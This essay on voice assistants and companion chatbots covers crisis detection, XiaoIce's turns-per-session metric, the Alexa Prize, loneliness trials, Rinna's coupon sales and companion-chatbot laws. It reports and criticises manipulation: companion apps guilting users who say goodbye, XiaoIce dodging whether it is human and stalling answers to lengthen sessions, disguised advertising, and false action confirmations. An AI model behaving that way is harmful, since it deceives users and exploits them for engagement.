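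The system has to hear the question correctly. The user has to mention the facts that matter, or the assistant has to ask for them. The answer has to be right, and the listener has to understand it. Suppose, for illustration, that these steps succeed 95%, 90%, 95% and 90% of the time, independently of one another. All four then succeed about 73% of the time:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

A model that always gave the right answer would raise this only to about 77%. A high score on a written medical exam is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

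Drugs are harder to identify by voice because some of their names sound alike, such as Celebrex, which treats arthritis pain, and Celexa, an antidepressant. A screen can show which drug the assistant is discussing, but a voice assistant without one has to say it, for example by beginning its answer with "Celexa, the antidepressant". This takes a second or two and gives the user a chance to correct a mistake.

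Asking for missing facts goes against the usual style of small talk. If a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give, the assistant should ask for the child's age and weight and the strength of the medicine. A system tuned for speed may skip the question, and one tuned for warmth may ask how the parent is coping instead. When the missing facts could change the answer, the assistant should ask for them or say plainly that it can't give a dose.

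Many medical remarks aren't questions. "My chest feels tight, I must be getting old" sounds like a joke about age, and a small-talk module could easily give a witty reply to someone who may be having a heart attack. Facebook's 2020 topic classifier missed almost three in ten test remarks about medical advice, even though they came from communities devoted to the subject, where people state their problems far more openly than they do at home.

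### "What is it?"

Distress is easy to mistake for banter because people often joke about it. In the XiaoIce conversation about the singing contest, the user complains with the Chinese word 郁闷. Zhou and colleagues translate it as "Boring", but it usually means feeling gloomy. XiaoIce asks, "What is it?" The user answers that it was nothing, "just being cute", and XiaoIce offers a hug and says everything will be all right.

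XiaoIce was right to ask a question, because one word couldn't show whether the user was playing or miserable, and asking took only one turn. Starting with the hug would have sounded just as friendly but wouldn't have clarified how the user felt.

Stronger signs of distress can trigger XiaoIce's comforting skill. In another published conversation, XiaoIce comforts a man who says a woman he loves has turned him down, though the paper doesn't specify which skill produced the replies. XiaoIce tells him that, by coincidence, somebody rejected it that day too. It calls him smart, cute and handsome and says there is always a next time. By then, he had been talking to XiaoIce for about two months and had come to prefer it whenever he needed someone to talk to.

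This is a kind, if partly invented, response to an ordinary disappointment, but it would be dangerously inadequate for someone thinking about suicide. A system can be popular for comforting people and still fail to recognize an emergency. Negative sentiment is also a poor sign of an emergency, since a football fan after a defeat may sound far more upset than a person who calmly says goodbye.

A crisis detector therefore has to look for signs of danger in the earlier conversation as well as the latest remark. Pleas for help are rare, so most of its alarms will be false. For example, if one remark in 10,000 is a plea for help, a million remarks contain 100. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other remarks raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

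An assistant that read out an emergency number every time would soon annoy people enough that they'd switch the feature off. A gentle question would bother them much less. If missing a plea is 1,000 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, then by the formula from the discussion of routing, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a real plea is above about 0.1%. The chance is nearly 2% for each of those alarms, so every one justifies asking "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?" or, for a vaguer remark, "Are you safe right now?" The assistant can then use the answer to decide whether to offer a crisis line, but it shouldn't wait for an answer if the first remark described an immediate danger.

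### Handing over to a person

The usual fallback replies are wrong for a user who needs help. Changing the subject worked well with Chirpy Cardinal's abusive users, but an assistant whose filter treats self-harm simply as forbidden content could respond to a plea for help by bringing up music. Miko 3 often answered children's sensitive questions by saying that a grown-up could explain them better. That is sensible when a five-year-old asks about drugs, but it would be a poor reply to a child who had just said that a grown-up at home was hurting them.

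It is difficult to decide how much an assistant should remember during a long conversation. Forgetting protected Miko 3 from being led into mature topics, but an assistant that forgets can't connect a remark about giving away a pet with one about not needing it any more. Remembering helps only if the safeguards keep working throughout the conversation. Murray and colleagues cite the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, as an example of safeguards that weakened over time. His family has sued OpenAI. Many household speakers now run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. One solution is to let the chat module forget while a separate safety component keeps a record of signs of danger for the rest of the conversation. That record would be some of the most sensitive data in the house, so the maker would also need a short limit on how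 long it is kept.

When handing a person in distress over to human help, the assistant should name a service that operates in the user's country and offer to place the call, since a person in despair may not remember a number heard once. If the call fails, it should say so and suggest contacting the emergency services or somebody nearby. It must not claim to have contacted anyone unless the call went through, because a false confirmation would be far worse here than for a request to play music.

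The volume of a spoken reply can also put a person in danger. If someone whispers that their partner has hit them, the partner may be in the next room and could overhear the assistant reading out the number of a domestic violence hotline. Sending the number to the person's phone is quieter, but on a shared account the message may reach the partner's phone instead. The assistant could first ask, quietly and in neutral words, whether it's a good time to talk.

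## When success means a longer conversation

Connecting a person in distress to a crisis line usually ends their conversation with the assistant, as does setting a timer correctly. Both count as successes if the maker measures finished tasks, but both lower the score if it measures how long people keep talking.

Besides counting active users, Microsoft measured the success of its chatbot XiaoIce mainly by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one conversation. Zhou and colleagues treat a higher CPS as a sign that the chatbot engages people better.

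### Two turns against ten

In the Markov decision process with which XiaoIce's makers model conversation, the reward is turns per session. If every turn earns one point, the value of a state *s* is the number of turns the software can expect from then on:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [1 + *p*(*s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)]

Here *p* is the probability that the user keeps talking after the reply or skill *a*, and *s*′ is the resulting conversation. The makers used this framework as a guide and improved XiaoIce by trial and error, so no program ever solved the equation for the whole system. The equation still shows which replies the measure favors.

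Suppose somebody asks when the last bus leaves. The assistant can give the time, hear "thanks" and say goodbye, which takes two turns. Or it can ask where the user is going, talk about the place for a while and give the time in the tenth turn. If success is measured by the number of turns, the second conversation scores 10 and the first scores 2.

The slow reply can win even if it annoys many people. If 40% of users give up after one turn and the other 60% stay for all ten, the average is

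0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 turns

That is still more than three times the direct answer's score, although four in ten people never find out when the bus leaves. A measure based on completing the task would reverse the ranking. With 10 points for giving the departure time and a penalty of 1 point per turn, the direct answer scores 8 and the slow one averages −0.4.

In a published example, XiaoIce delays telling a user the time. This follows the same pattern, though its makers present the delay as a way to understand what the user wants.

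### From 1 to 23

Shum and colleagues list how many turns they expect from different kinds of system, and Zhou and colleagues add figures for XiaoIce, the Alexa Prize and conversations between people.

| Kind of conversation | Turns per session |
|---|---|
| Web search | 1 |
| Ordinary personal assistant | 1 to 3 |
| Longer tasks, such as planning a trip | 3 to 7 |
| Between people | 9 |
| Alexa Prize socialbots, 2018 | 14.6 |
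| XiaoIce, July 2018 | 23 |

The figure for people comes from a user study by XiaoIce's makers, who give no details of it. The socialbots worked by voice while XiaoIce mostly exchanged written messages, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable either. The makers present XiaoIce's lead over human conversation as an achievement, but people often stop talking because one of them has something else to do, and a chatbot never has anything else to do.

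Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a bot could raise its score by stalling, since a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current conversation. They argue that few people would come back to such a bot, so they average the score over millions of users and typically one to six months. Their argument that task skills shorten sessions but build trust also relies on long-run effects.

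Averaging over a long period is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people who stop using the assistant no longer count toward the average. Suppose 100 people ask the slow assistant about the bus, and the 40 who gave up never use it again. The average on the first day is 6.4 turns. On the second day only the 60 patient users are left, so the average rises to 10 even though the assistant has lost 40% of its users. The remaining users may get bored and talk less, as the makers expect, but the number of active users shows the damage much more directly.

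The makers' own results show how far the two measures can diverge. In a test on the Chinese social network Weibo, a new empathy module made no significant difference to turns per session, but the number of active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million over three months. Zhou and colleagues call the module the most important feature of XiaoIce's sixth generation. They don't report how much use grew without it, so publicity or other changes may explain part of the rise. If the module caused most of the rise, their main measure of engagement failed to reflect their biggest improvement. That would support their view that people value more than long sessions, but it would also weaken the case for measuring engagement by counting turns.

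XiaoIce's average had stayed at 23 turns per session since August 2016, while its active users grew from 150 million to 660 million. Its makers say that new task skills pulled the average down while better conversation held it up, which is plausible. If a fifth of all sessions became two-turn tasks, the remaining chats would have to average about 28 turns to keep the overall figure at 23. The average can therefore stay the same while tasks get faster and chats get longer.

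At least one test was also short for a company that relied on long-run averages. In that two-week test, adding the neural generator and the store of single sentences increased conversation length by 0.5 turns per session. Two weeks is long enough to find out whether people keep talking, but not whether they are glad of it months later.

### Twenty minutes and four stars

The Alexa Prize's goal of 20 minutes and at least 4 out of 5 combined length with a rating.

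In the finals, one person talked to the bot while three judges listened, and the conversation ended when two of the three judges wanted it to. This rule was sensible because it kept a bot from gaining extra minutes just because the person talking to it was too polite to leave. The judges then rated the conversation from one to five stars.

Ordinary customers rated the socialbots by answering the question "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Their answers measure whether people enjoyed themselves, which is worth knowing, but a charming bot that invented its facts could still score well. The contest also gave no credit for satisfying someone in a short conversation, so a pleasant five minutes about a film counted as only a quarter of the twenty-minute goal.

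During the 2018 contest, the length of the bots' conversations grew much faster than their ratings. Khatri and colleagues report that the average rating rose by 14%, to 3.61, while the average number of turns rose by 54%, to 14.6. The median duration rose by 92% but was still only 2 minutes 18 seconds. According to Amazon, more than 10% of conversations with the three finalists lasted at least 10 minutes, so a minority of long conversations probably raised the average number of turns well above what a typical customer had.

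Gunrock won the 2018 final with a score of 3.1, and its conversations lasted 9 minutes 59 seconds on average. The previous year's winner had scored 3.17 and averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds. Different people judged the two finals, so the small drop means little, but both winners' conversations lasted only about half the target time, and both scores were well below four stars.

### An affectionate 18-year-old

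To design XiaoIce's character for China, its makers analyzed the conversations of millions of people and labeled each person as having a "desired" persona or not. Swearing, bullying and inappropriate requests counted against a person. Most of those who passed were young women, so the makers gave XiaoIce the persona of an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. (Shum and colleagues had given her age as 19.)

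The method selects for good manners, but it also produces a companion that no real teenager could match. In one published conversation, a man in his seventh week of using XiaoIce remarks that it always answers within seconds. XiaoIce replies, "For you, I'd like to do everything." He says he has never felt this way before.

Zhou and colleagues recognize the danger. They write that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality is impossible to find in real people, that it could give users unrealistic expectations, and that users might become addicted after chatting for a very long time. They say that XiaoIce can never replace a human companion and should help people connect with each other, and that its makers should never leave users confused about whether they are talking to a machine.

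The same paper opens with a conversation that breaks this last rule. When a man first meets XiaoIce, he asks whether it is human, and it tells him he will know after chatting with it more. The reply avoids the question and gives him a reason to continue, so it is a good one by the makers' measure.

The longest voice conversation in the paper lasted 6 hours 3 minutes and covered 53 topics and 16 tasks. The longest written one, also in China, lasted 29 hours 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. The makers checked with the users that they were people, not bots. To protect users' health, the makers limited each session to 30 minutes, which forces people to take a short break.

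That 30-minute limit interrupts very long sessions but not most ordinary ones. In one published session, a woman and XiaoIce exchanged 34 turns in 31 minutes. At that pace, 30 minutes allows about 33 turns, well above the average of 23. She could also start again after the break.

Her conversation shows how hard it is to judge length. It began at half past midnight, when she was exhausted from waiting for a late train and said good night. XiaoIce answered, "But I am not sleepy yet." It soon suggested that they both go to bed, and she said goodbye but kept writing. When she said that this time it really was good night, XiaoIce joked that it was almost time to say good morning, and soon asked whether she sometimes felt lonely. She had recently been through a breakup, and she went on to talk about love and what she wanted from a boyfriend. XiaoIce's makers report that she felt much better by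 the end.

The user may have needed sleep, or she may have needed to talk enough to justify staying up another half hour. The session counts as 34 turns in either case. XiaoIce's makers also say it can suggest going to bed if someone starts a long conversation at two in the morning. That is considerate, but if the user takes the suggestion, the session is shorter and scores lower on their main measure.

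### "Before you go"

Companion apps built on large language models now use XiaoIce's trick with goodbyes much more forcefully. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested 200 farewells in each of six apps. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people checked each reply for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something or ignoring the goodbye.

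They found manipulation in 59% of the answers from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, produced none. The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The difference between the apps matters more than the average because it means manipulation is avoidable.

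To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot's reply to the goodbye varied, and people could leave at once or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 |
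| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that the bot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Hinting at one more thing increased the number of messages by 1.31 standard deviations, a very large effect. The hint worked through curiosity, while the other answers worked partly by making people angry enough to reply. Enjoyment explained none of the extra talk. Of 250 people who had answered the manipulative messages, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it.

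A maker who counted turns would see this as progress. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of chatbot conversations, in which between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye. If the hint added 3.37 messages to each of those, it would raise the average for all conversations by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 turns. That is about as much as XiaoIce gained from its topic manager or from adding new ways to produce replies. In a two-week test, the maker couldn't tell from turn counts alone whether conversations had improved or the bot was keeping people from leaving.

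In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, and the needy and coercive versions did the most harm. This somewhat supports the XiaoIce makers' faith in the long run. But the hint that worked best is also among the gentlest, so users may not resent it enough to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues contrast these apps with Siri and Alexa, which they call neutral and transactional. Few people say goodbye to a speaker after setting a timer, and "stop" ends most exchanges. The risk begins when the same speaker also holds long conversations. "One more thing" would sound natural from a kitchen speaker, and people who reply out of politeness on a screen may do so at least as readily aloud.

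### Four weeks with a chatbot

The study closest to everyday use of a voice assistant is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

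People talked longest to the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. After controlling for time spent, the voice groups ended up slightly less lonely than the text group (regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11). These advantages faded among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice also spent less time with other people than heavy users of text did.

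In all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and they socialized less. The coefficients were small, from 0.03 for loneliness to 0.10 for dependence. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so this part of the study can't show that long conversations caused loneliness; lonely people may have talked more. The average participant became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

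*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. The researchers made the versions by adjusting a language model's internal activity, then assigned each of 2,028 adults to one of them for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

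At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. But the gap in attachment grew over the month, with people on average about 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended than when conversations with the cold ones did. The researchers classified 23% of all participants as wanting their AI more while liking it less. They estimate that a warm version produces one additional such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional subjects.

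The warm versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). Participants who discussed emotional subjects ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect.

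People became most attached to the moderately warm version, while the most effusive one put them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Amazon's engineers were working to restore some of Alexa+'s character that year, so the finding is relevant to home assistants as well as companion apps. The trial also suggests that a maker loses little by limiting warmth, because people rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful.

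Four weeks is short compared with the years a household may keep a smart speaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect on well-being of about −0.02, which is very small for any one person.

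Causation may also run in the other direction. The study measured time with other people only at the second survey, so someone who had lost touch with friends for other reasons could have turned to a chatbot afterward. Almost two-thirds of the original group were missing from that survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they can't rule out that the missing people fared differently.

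Character.AI's users choose a character and talk to it privately, whereas people often share a smart speaker and ask it for things like the weather. The results apply best to people who live alone and use their assistant for conversation most days, and poorly to a family that mostly uses it for music. Still, makers shouldn't assume that people won't seek companionship from a product because it is called an assistant. In the British researchers' survey, a third of adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and far more of them used general-purpose systems than apps designed for it.

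### Company when nobody else is there

Measuring success by conversation length can reward a chatbot for clinging to users, but it also counts conversations that help them. Controlled studies partly support the XiaoIce users who said that it comforted them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted with an AI companion every day for a week reported less loneliness after a chat than before it. The average drop was about 7.6 points from a starting average of 36.6, which was more than they had expected. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in a comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-in itself felt like care, so the chatbot didn't cause all of the improvement.

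Relief after a chat may not last. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on a trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend.

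A university is full of other new students who also want company, but a widower who can't easily leave the house may have nobody to text, and his alternative to the assistant could be the television. The studies above are weak evidence about him. The people whom Zhang and colleagues reached a second time had a median age of 26, and none was older than 66. He may also get more from a voice assistant than a student gets from a chatbot, because he can use it without typing or good eyesight, and the same device can remind him to take his medicine. If he enjoys talking to it for half an hour about the football of his youth, the length of the conversation is a benefit, and a five-minute limit would make the assistant worse for him.

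Fears of addiction may be exaggerated for ordinary users too. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games, and predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial of this design with 183 people, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot over the following four weeks. People assigned to a chatbot by researchers may feel less for it than people who sought one out, so the result is less reassuring about lonely users than about casual ones.

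### A coupon for cookies

Longer conversations also give a company more chances to sell something. Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce, could send users coupons from a grocery store. In an example from Shum and colleagues, a user says, "I am so hungry," and Rinna suggests cookies. When the user wonders what kind, Rinna says its favorite is a crisp one and describes the coconut flavor. The user is interested, so Rinna tells them to say "please give me a coupon", and they do.

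Rinna's makers regard this as considerate because it waited until it was clear what the user wanted, but the user had said only that they were hungry. Rinna introduced the cookies, recommended a product as its personal favorite although it can't eat, and supplied the words of the request, so the advertisement looked like something the user had asked for.

It apparently worked. Shum and colleagues report a much higher conversion rate (the share of people who go on to buy) than the store got from coupon markets or advertising campaigns, though they give no figures. They explain that few people state their needs as explicit requests, and that a long conversation reveals much more about what someone might want. This gives a company a commercial reason to prefer longer conversations. XiaoIce could also steer a conversation toward a chosen topic by favoring the replies closest to it at every turn.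 Its makers describe this as a way to reach positive subjects, but the same method would also work for steering people toward a product such as cookies.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's earnings call of July 31, 2025, that as people had longer conversations with Alexa+, its current assistant, advertising could over time help them discover products and bring in revenue. An advertisement on a screen can carry a label that stays visible. On a speaker, the recommendation comes in the same voice that has just asked about the user's day, and listeners will know that a shop paid for it only if the assistant says so aloud.

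## Choosing between engagement and control

When a voice assistant uses the same voice for advertisements, jokes and weather forecasts, listeners depend on its maker to make clear which is which. How well the maker can do this depends largely on how closely it has integrated small talk with tasks. Companies have tried four main designs with the public.

| Design and product | What it gains | Failures it admits | Switching off a fault | What the user can predict |
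|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted personality: the original Alexa | Staff can read every line before release | No good answer to most remarks | Delete the line | Familiar questions get familiar answers |
| Small talk as the catch-all: Alice in 2017 | A reply to almost anything | Chat in answer to commands; agreement about shooting people | Block one reply or topic at a time | Little, since the same question can get different answers |
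| Separate mode: the Alexa Prize | Ordinary commands never reach the chat software | Offensive replies during a chat; commands that the chat software can't carry out | Shut down one socialbot and leave Alexa running | When the chat starts and how to stop it |
| One language model: Alexa+ | Loosely worded requests and chat in one conversation | False confirmations and unwanted actions | Change the prompt, tighten a filter or restore an older version | That "turn on the lights" should work, but not which remarks count as requests |

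The original Alexa had scripts for popular questions such as "What is the meaning of life?", and Dastin reports that human editors at Amazon wrote many of the answers. Editors can delete a scripted answer the same day they decide it was a mistake. But scripts cover only the questions their writers anticipated, and they don't make the rest of the assistant safe. For example, Alexa's dare involving a coin and a socket came from the web rather than a script.

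The speed of removal matters because a fault keeps reaching people until somebody stops it. If a shocking reply turns up in one conversation in 34,000 and the assistant holds a million conversations a day, about 29 people a day will hear it. The reply will reach about one person if staff remove it within an hour, but more than 600 if they take three weeks.

A single model is the hardest of the four to repair quickly without side effects. Amazon's engineers found that a prompt change that improves how the assistant handles lights can worsen how it handles music. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but restoring an older version also removes any improvements in the new one. The published Alexa+ repairs that took weeks were for strange noises, so they are only a rough guide to how long removing a bad opinion would take.

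For a shared speaker, the separate mode gives the most control relative to its drawbacks, mainly that people have to know the starting phrase. Google chose a middle option with Gemini for Home, which it began rolling out in October 2025. A language model handles ordinary requests, but people start a longer conversation, called Gemini Live, by saying "Hey Google, let's chat."

A maker could also keep one model and give it two sets of permissions. In the ordinary state, it could act but would say little. In the chat state, it could talk freely but would need a clear "yes" from the user before changing anything in the house. The model could still interpret loosely worded requests, and the assistant would regain some of the predictability of separate modes, but the chat itself would be no safer.

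### Eight controls and the evidence for them

Makers can add further controls to any of these designs. Few have good evidence behind them.

| Control | Example | Tested or only asserted? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | Alexa | Asserted |
| Confirmation before an action | Alice's taxi orders | Asserted |
| A signal that chat has begun | The Alexa Prize announcement | Used with the public, effect unknown |
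| Child settings | Miko 3 with the age set to five | Tested, with failures |
| Session limits | XiaoIce's 30 minutes | Asserted |
| Staged release | Alice's test version in 2017 | Used, but serious faults got through |
| Transcript review | Chirpy Cardinal | Tested, and it found far more errors than users' complaints did |
| Chat off, tasks on | Leaving Alexa+ for the older Alexa | Users' reports |

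**Shorter answers** are the easiest for a user to get. McClure (2026), in *Common Problems With Amazon Alexa And How To Fix Them*, tells owners they can use software or speak to the device to fix an Alexa that "talks too much". Brevity removes the teasing and the unwanted follow-up questions, but not dangerous replies, which can be as short as "They must be!" It could also make a medical answer worse if the assistant drops the question about a child's weight, so a maker should apply the setting to banter but not to warnings.

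Yandex explained in 2018 that in Alice's early taxi service, Alice filled in the order page and the user confirmed by pressing the order button. The user could check the address first, and speech from a television in the background couldn't confirm the order. A speaker without a screen has to read the details aloud and accept a spoken "yes", which might come from a child or a film.

Asking for confirmation is also useless if the assistant then fails to act. BGR describes a user who told Alexa+ to turn off a light in 10 minutes. Alexa seemed to get stuck creating and confirming a one-time routine, and the light stayed on. A safer method is to have the model write the tool call first. Ordinary software then reads the details aloud and, if the user says "yes", runs that exact call, so the model can't change it after the user confirms.

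**A distinct voice** for chat would let listeners tell which kind of answer they were hearing, even if they came into the room after the announcement. This is easy to build when chat has its own module. With a single model, a reply such as "Done. Rough day?" is half task and half chat, so the software would have to change voices mid-reply. None of the products described here shows whether people would find that helpful or odd.

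**Personal settings** depend on the assistant recognizing who is speaking, and visitors have no profile. Even knowing the user's correct age may not prevent unsuitable responses, as Miko 3's dance from a shooting game showed. FoloToy's improved bear suggests that makers can fix such faults.

**Session limits** rarely affect an ordinary chat and do little to prevent bad replies. At the pace of XiaoIce's late-night conversation about the breakup, a one-hour limit allows about 66 turns. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad reply is 6% over one hour and 12% over two. These limits may help with exhaustion or dependence, but reducing bad replies would require a much shorter limit, which many people would resent.

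**Staged release** means giving a new version to a small share of users first. In the example above, a maker would need about 102,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once. If 1% of users get the new version and hold 10,000 conversations a day, that takes about 10 days, and about three people hear the fault. A full release would expose about 290 people in the same time.

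However, someone has to notice the fault and report it. If only one person in ten does, the maker needs about 100 days for the same chance of receiving a report. This may partly explain why Alice's test period, which began in May 2017, didn't prevent the conversations about shooting people that October.

**Transcript review** helps a maker find faults sooner, because reviewers can spot ones that nobody reports, as See and Manning's annotators did with Chirpy Cardinal. However, it lets strangers read private conversations. A maker can reduce this intrusion by reviewing a small random sample from people who have agreed to this, along with the replies that users flag.

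When something goes badly wrong, the control that would help most is one that turns off small talk while tasks keep working. In June 2026, the closest option for Alexa+ users was to leave Alexa+ altogether. According to BGR, some had done so to get back a simpler and more responsive assistant. But they also lost the ability to make loosely worded requests, which has little to do with small talk. A more precise control would leave tool calls on and restrict speech to confirmations, facts from a named source and fixed emergency messages. The emergency messages have to stay on so that a person in despair doesn't just hear "Sorry, I can't help with that" when small talk is off.

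The current assistants offer only some of these controls. Alexa+ has a light that shows when it is listening and settings for stored recordings. Gemini for Home has a starting phrase for longer conversations. Yandex offers an alternative wake phrase for families with a member named Alice. In 2023, users started its language model with a separate phrase, but Yandex has since moved toward choosing a model automatically. This is convenient, but users lose a signal for when to expect made-up facts.

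### Customers as testers

The best argument for testing socialbots on customers, as Amazon did, is that no other setting quite resembles a household. Students in a laboratory don't mumble over a running tap or talk to a speaker because they can't sleep. The customers' recordings also improved Amazon's speech recognition, and Stanford's researchers needed users who were really being abusive to find that changing the subject discourages abuse.

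The separate mode was a safeguard too, since only people who asked for a chat took part.

The first argument against offering these chats is that customers carried the risk, while Amazon and the teams gained data and publicity. Customers got a few minutes' entertainment, and in one case a bot advised a customer to kill their foster parents. The announcement told the person who asked for the chat what to expect, but a child who walked in two minutes later would not have agreed to anything. Dastin quotes Marc Groman, who teaches privacy law at Georgetown, asking how Amazon would ensure that the data it shared was used responsibly.

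Much of the testing could also have been done elsewhere. Xu and colleagues trained their most effective single filter on conversations with people they had paid to provoke their chatbots. Paid testing is affordable even for fairly rare faults. At five minutes each, 102,000 conversations take 8,500 hours. At $20 an hour, that costs $170,000, about a third of the winning team's prize.

Paid testers won't behave exactly like families, so some public testing is unavoidable. The reasonable order is to pay people to find the glaring failures first, then offer the chat to adults who ask for it. By that standard, Amazon's arrangement was better than the release of Alice's chat engine, which answered unrecognized commands for a whole country, so anyone who phrased a command badly could become a tester. The same objection applies to a single model that chats with everyone by default.

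### When a speaker counts as a companion

Several laws now regulate companion chatbots, and some are broad enough to reach a speaker that makes small talk.

| Law | What brings an assistant under it | A main duty | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | It can meet a user's social needs | Have a protocol for users who mention suicide | In force since January 1, 2026 |
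| California SB 1119 | Same definition | Limit children's sessions by default | Signed; main duties start July 1, 2027 |
| New York Article 47 | It simulates a lasting human relationship | Remind users every three hours that it isn't human | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| New York Article 48 | It is generative and gives ongoing, adaptive replies | Keep humanlike features from minors | Signed; starts January 1, 2027 |
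| China's interim measures | It offers continuing emotional interaction | Prompt a break after two hours | In force since July 15, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | It interacts directly with people | Tell people that it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Applies from August 2, 2026, under the Act's original timetable |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Examples of this capability include having humanlike features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a maker can't avoid it by calling the product an assistant.

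The law exempts a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant, but only if it does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions and does not "generate outputs that are likely to elicit emotional responses in the user".

A speaker that only sets timers and reads forecasts meets both conditions for the exemption. If it answers "I feel sad" by offering a hug, its maker will struggle to argue that an emotional response is unlikely. If it remembers the remark and asks the next evening whether the user feels better, it has arguably begun to sustain a relationship. Either feature is enough to lose the exemption. Alexa+ can already answer "I'm bored" by returning to an earlier conversation about travel.

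If the speaker loses the exemption, it counts as a companion chatbot only if it also fits the main definition. In practice, both questions would depend on much the same evidence.

The condition about emotions is very broad if taken literally, because a good joke or a sad song elicits an emotional response. California's lawmakers presumably didn't mean to regulate every speaker that plays music, so courts will have to interpret the condition more narrowly.

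Law firms disagree about the exemption. Bass, Berry & Sims tells clients that the law doesn't cover stand-alone devices that process voice commands, such as digital assistants. ZwillGen concludes that the law's obligations apply if a system can serve social or emotional needs. The law's text supports ZwillGen's reading better, since Bass, Berry & Sims's summary leaves out both of the exemption's conditions. In *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, Crowell & Moring warns that the law could cover even a website's chatbot if it remembers users and seems friendly. The exemption covers only a stand-alone speaker, so it doesn't apply to the same assistant in a phone app.

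SB 243 is fairly easy to comply with. The maker must publish its suicide protocol, refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A maker that is unsure whether it is exempt may do better to comply than to argue that it is exempt.

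From July 2027, misjudging whether a voice assistant meets California's definition of a companion chatbot will have more serious consequences for its maker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the law is also called "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the definition from SB 243 and requires the maker either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. These include a default limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, with memory of past conversations switched off.

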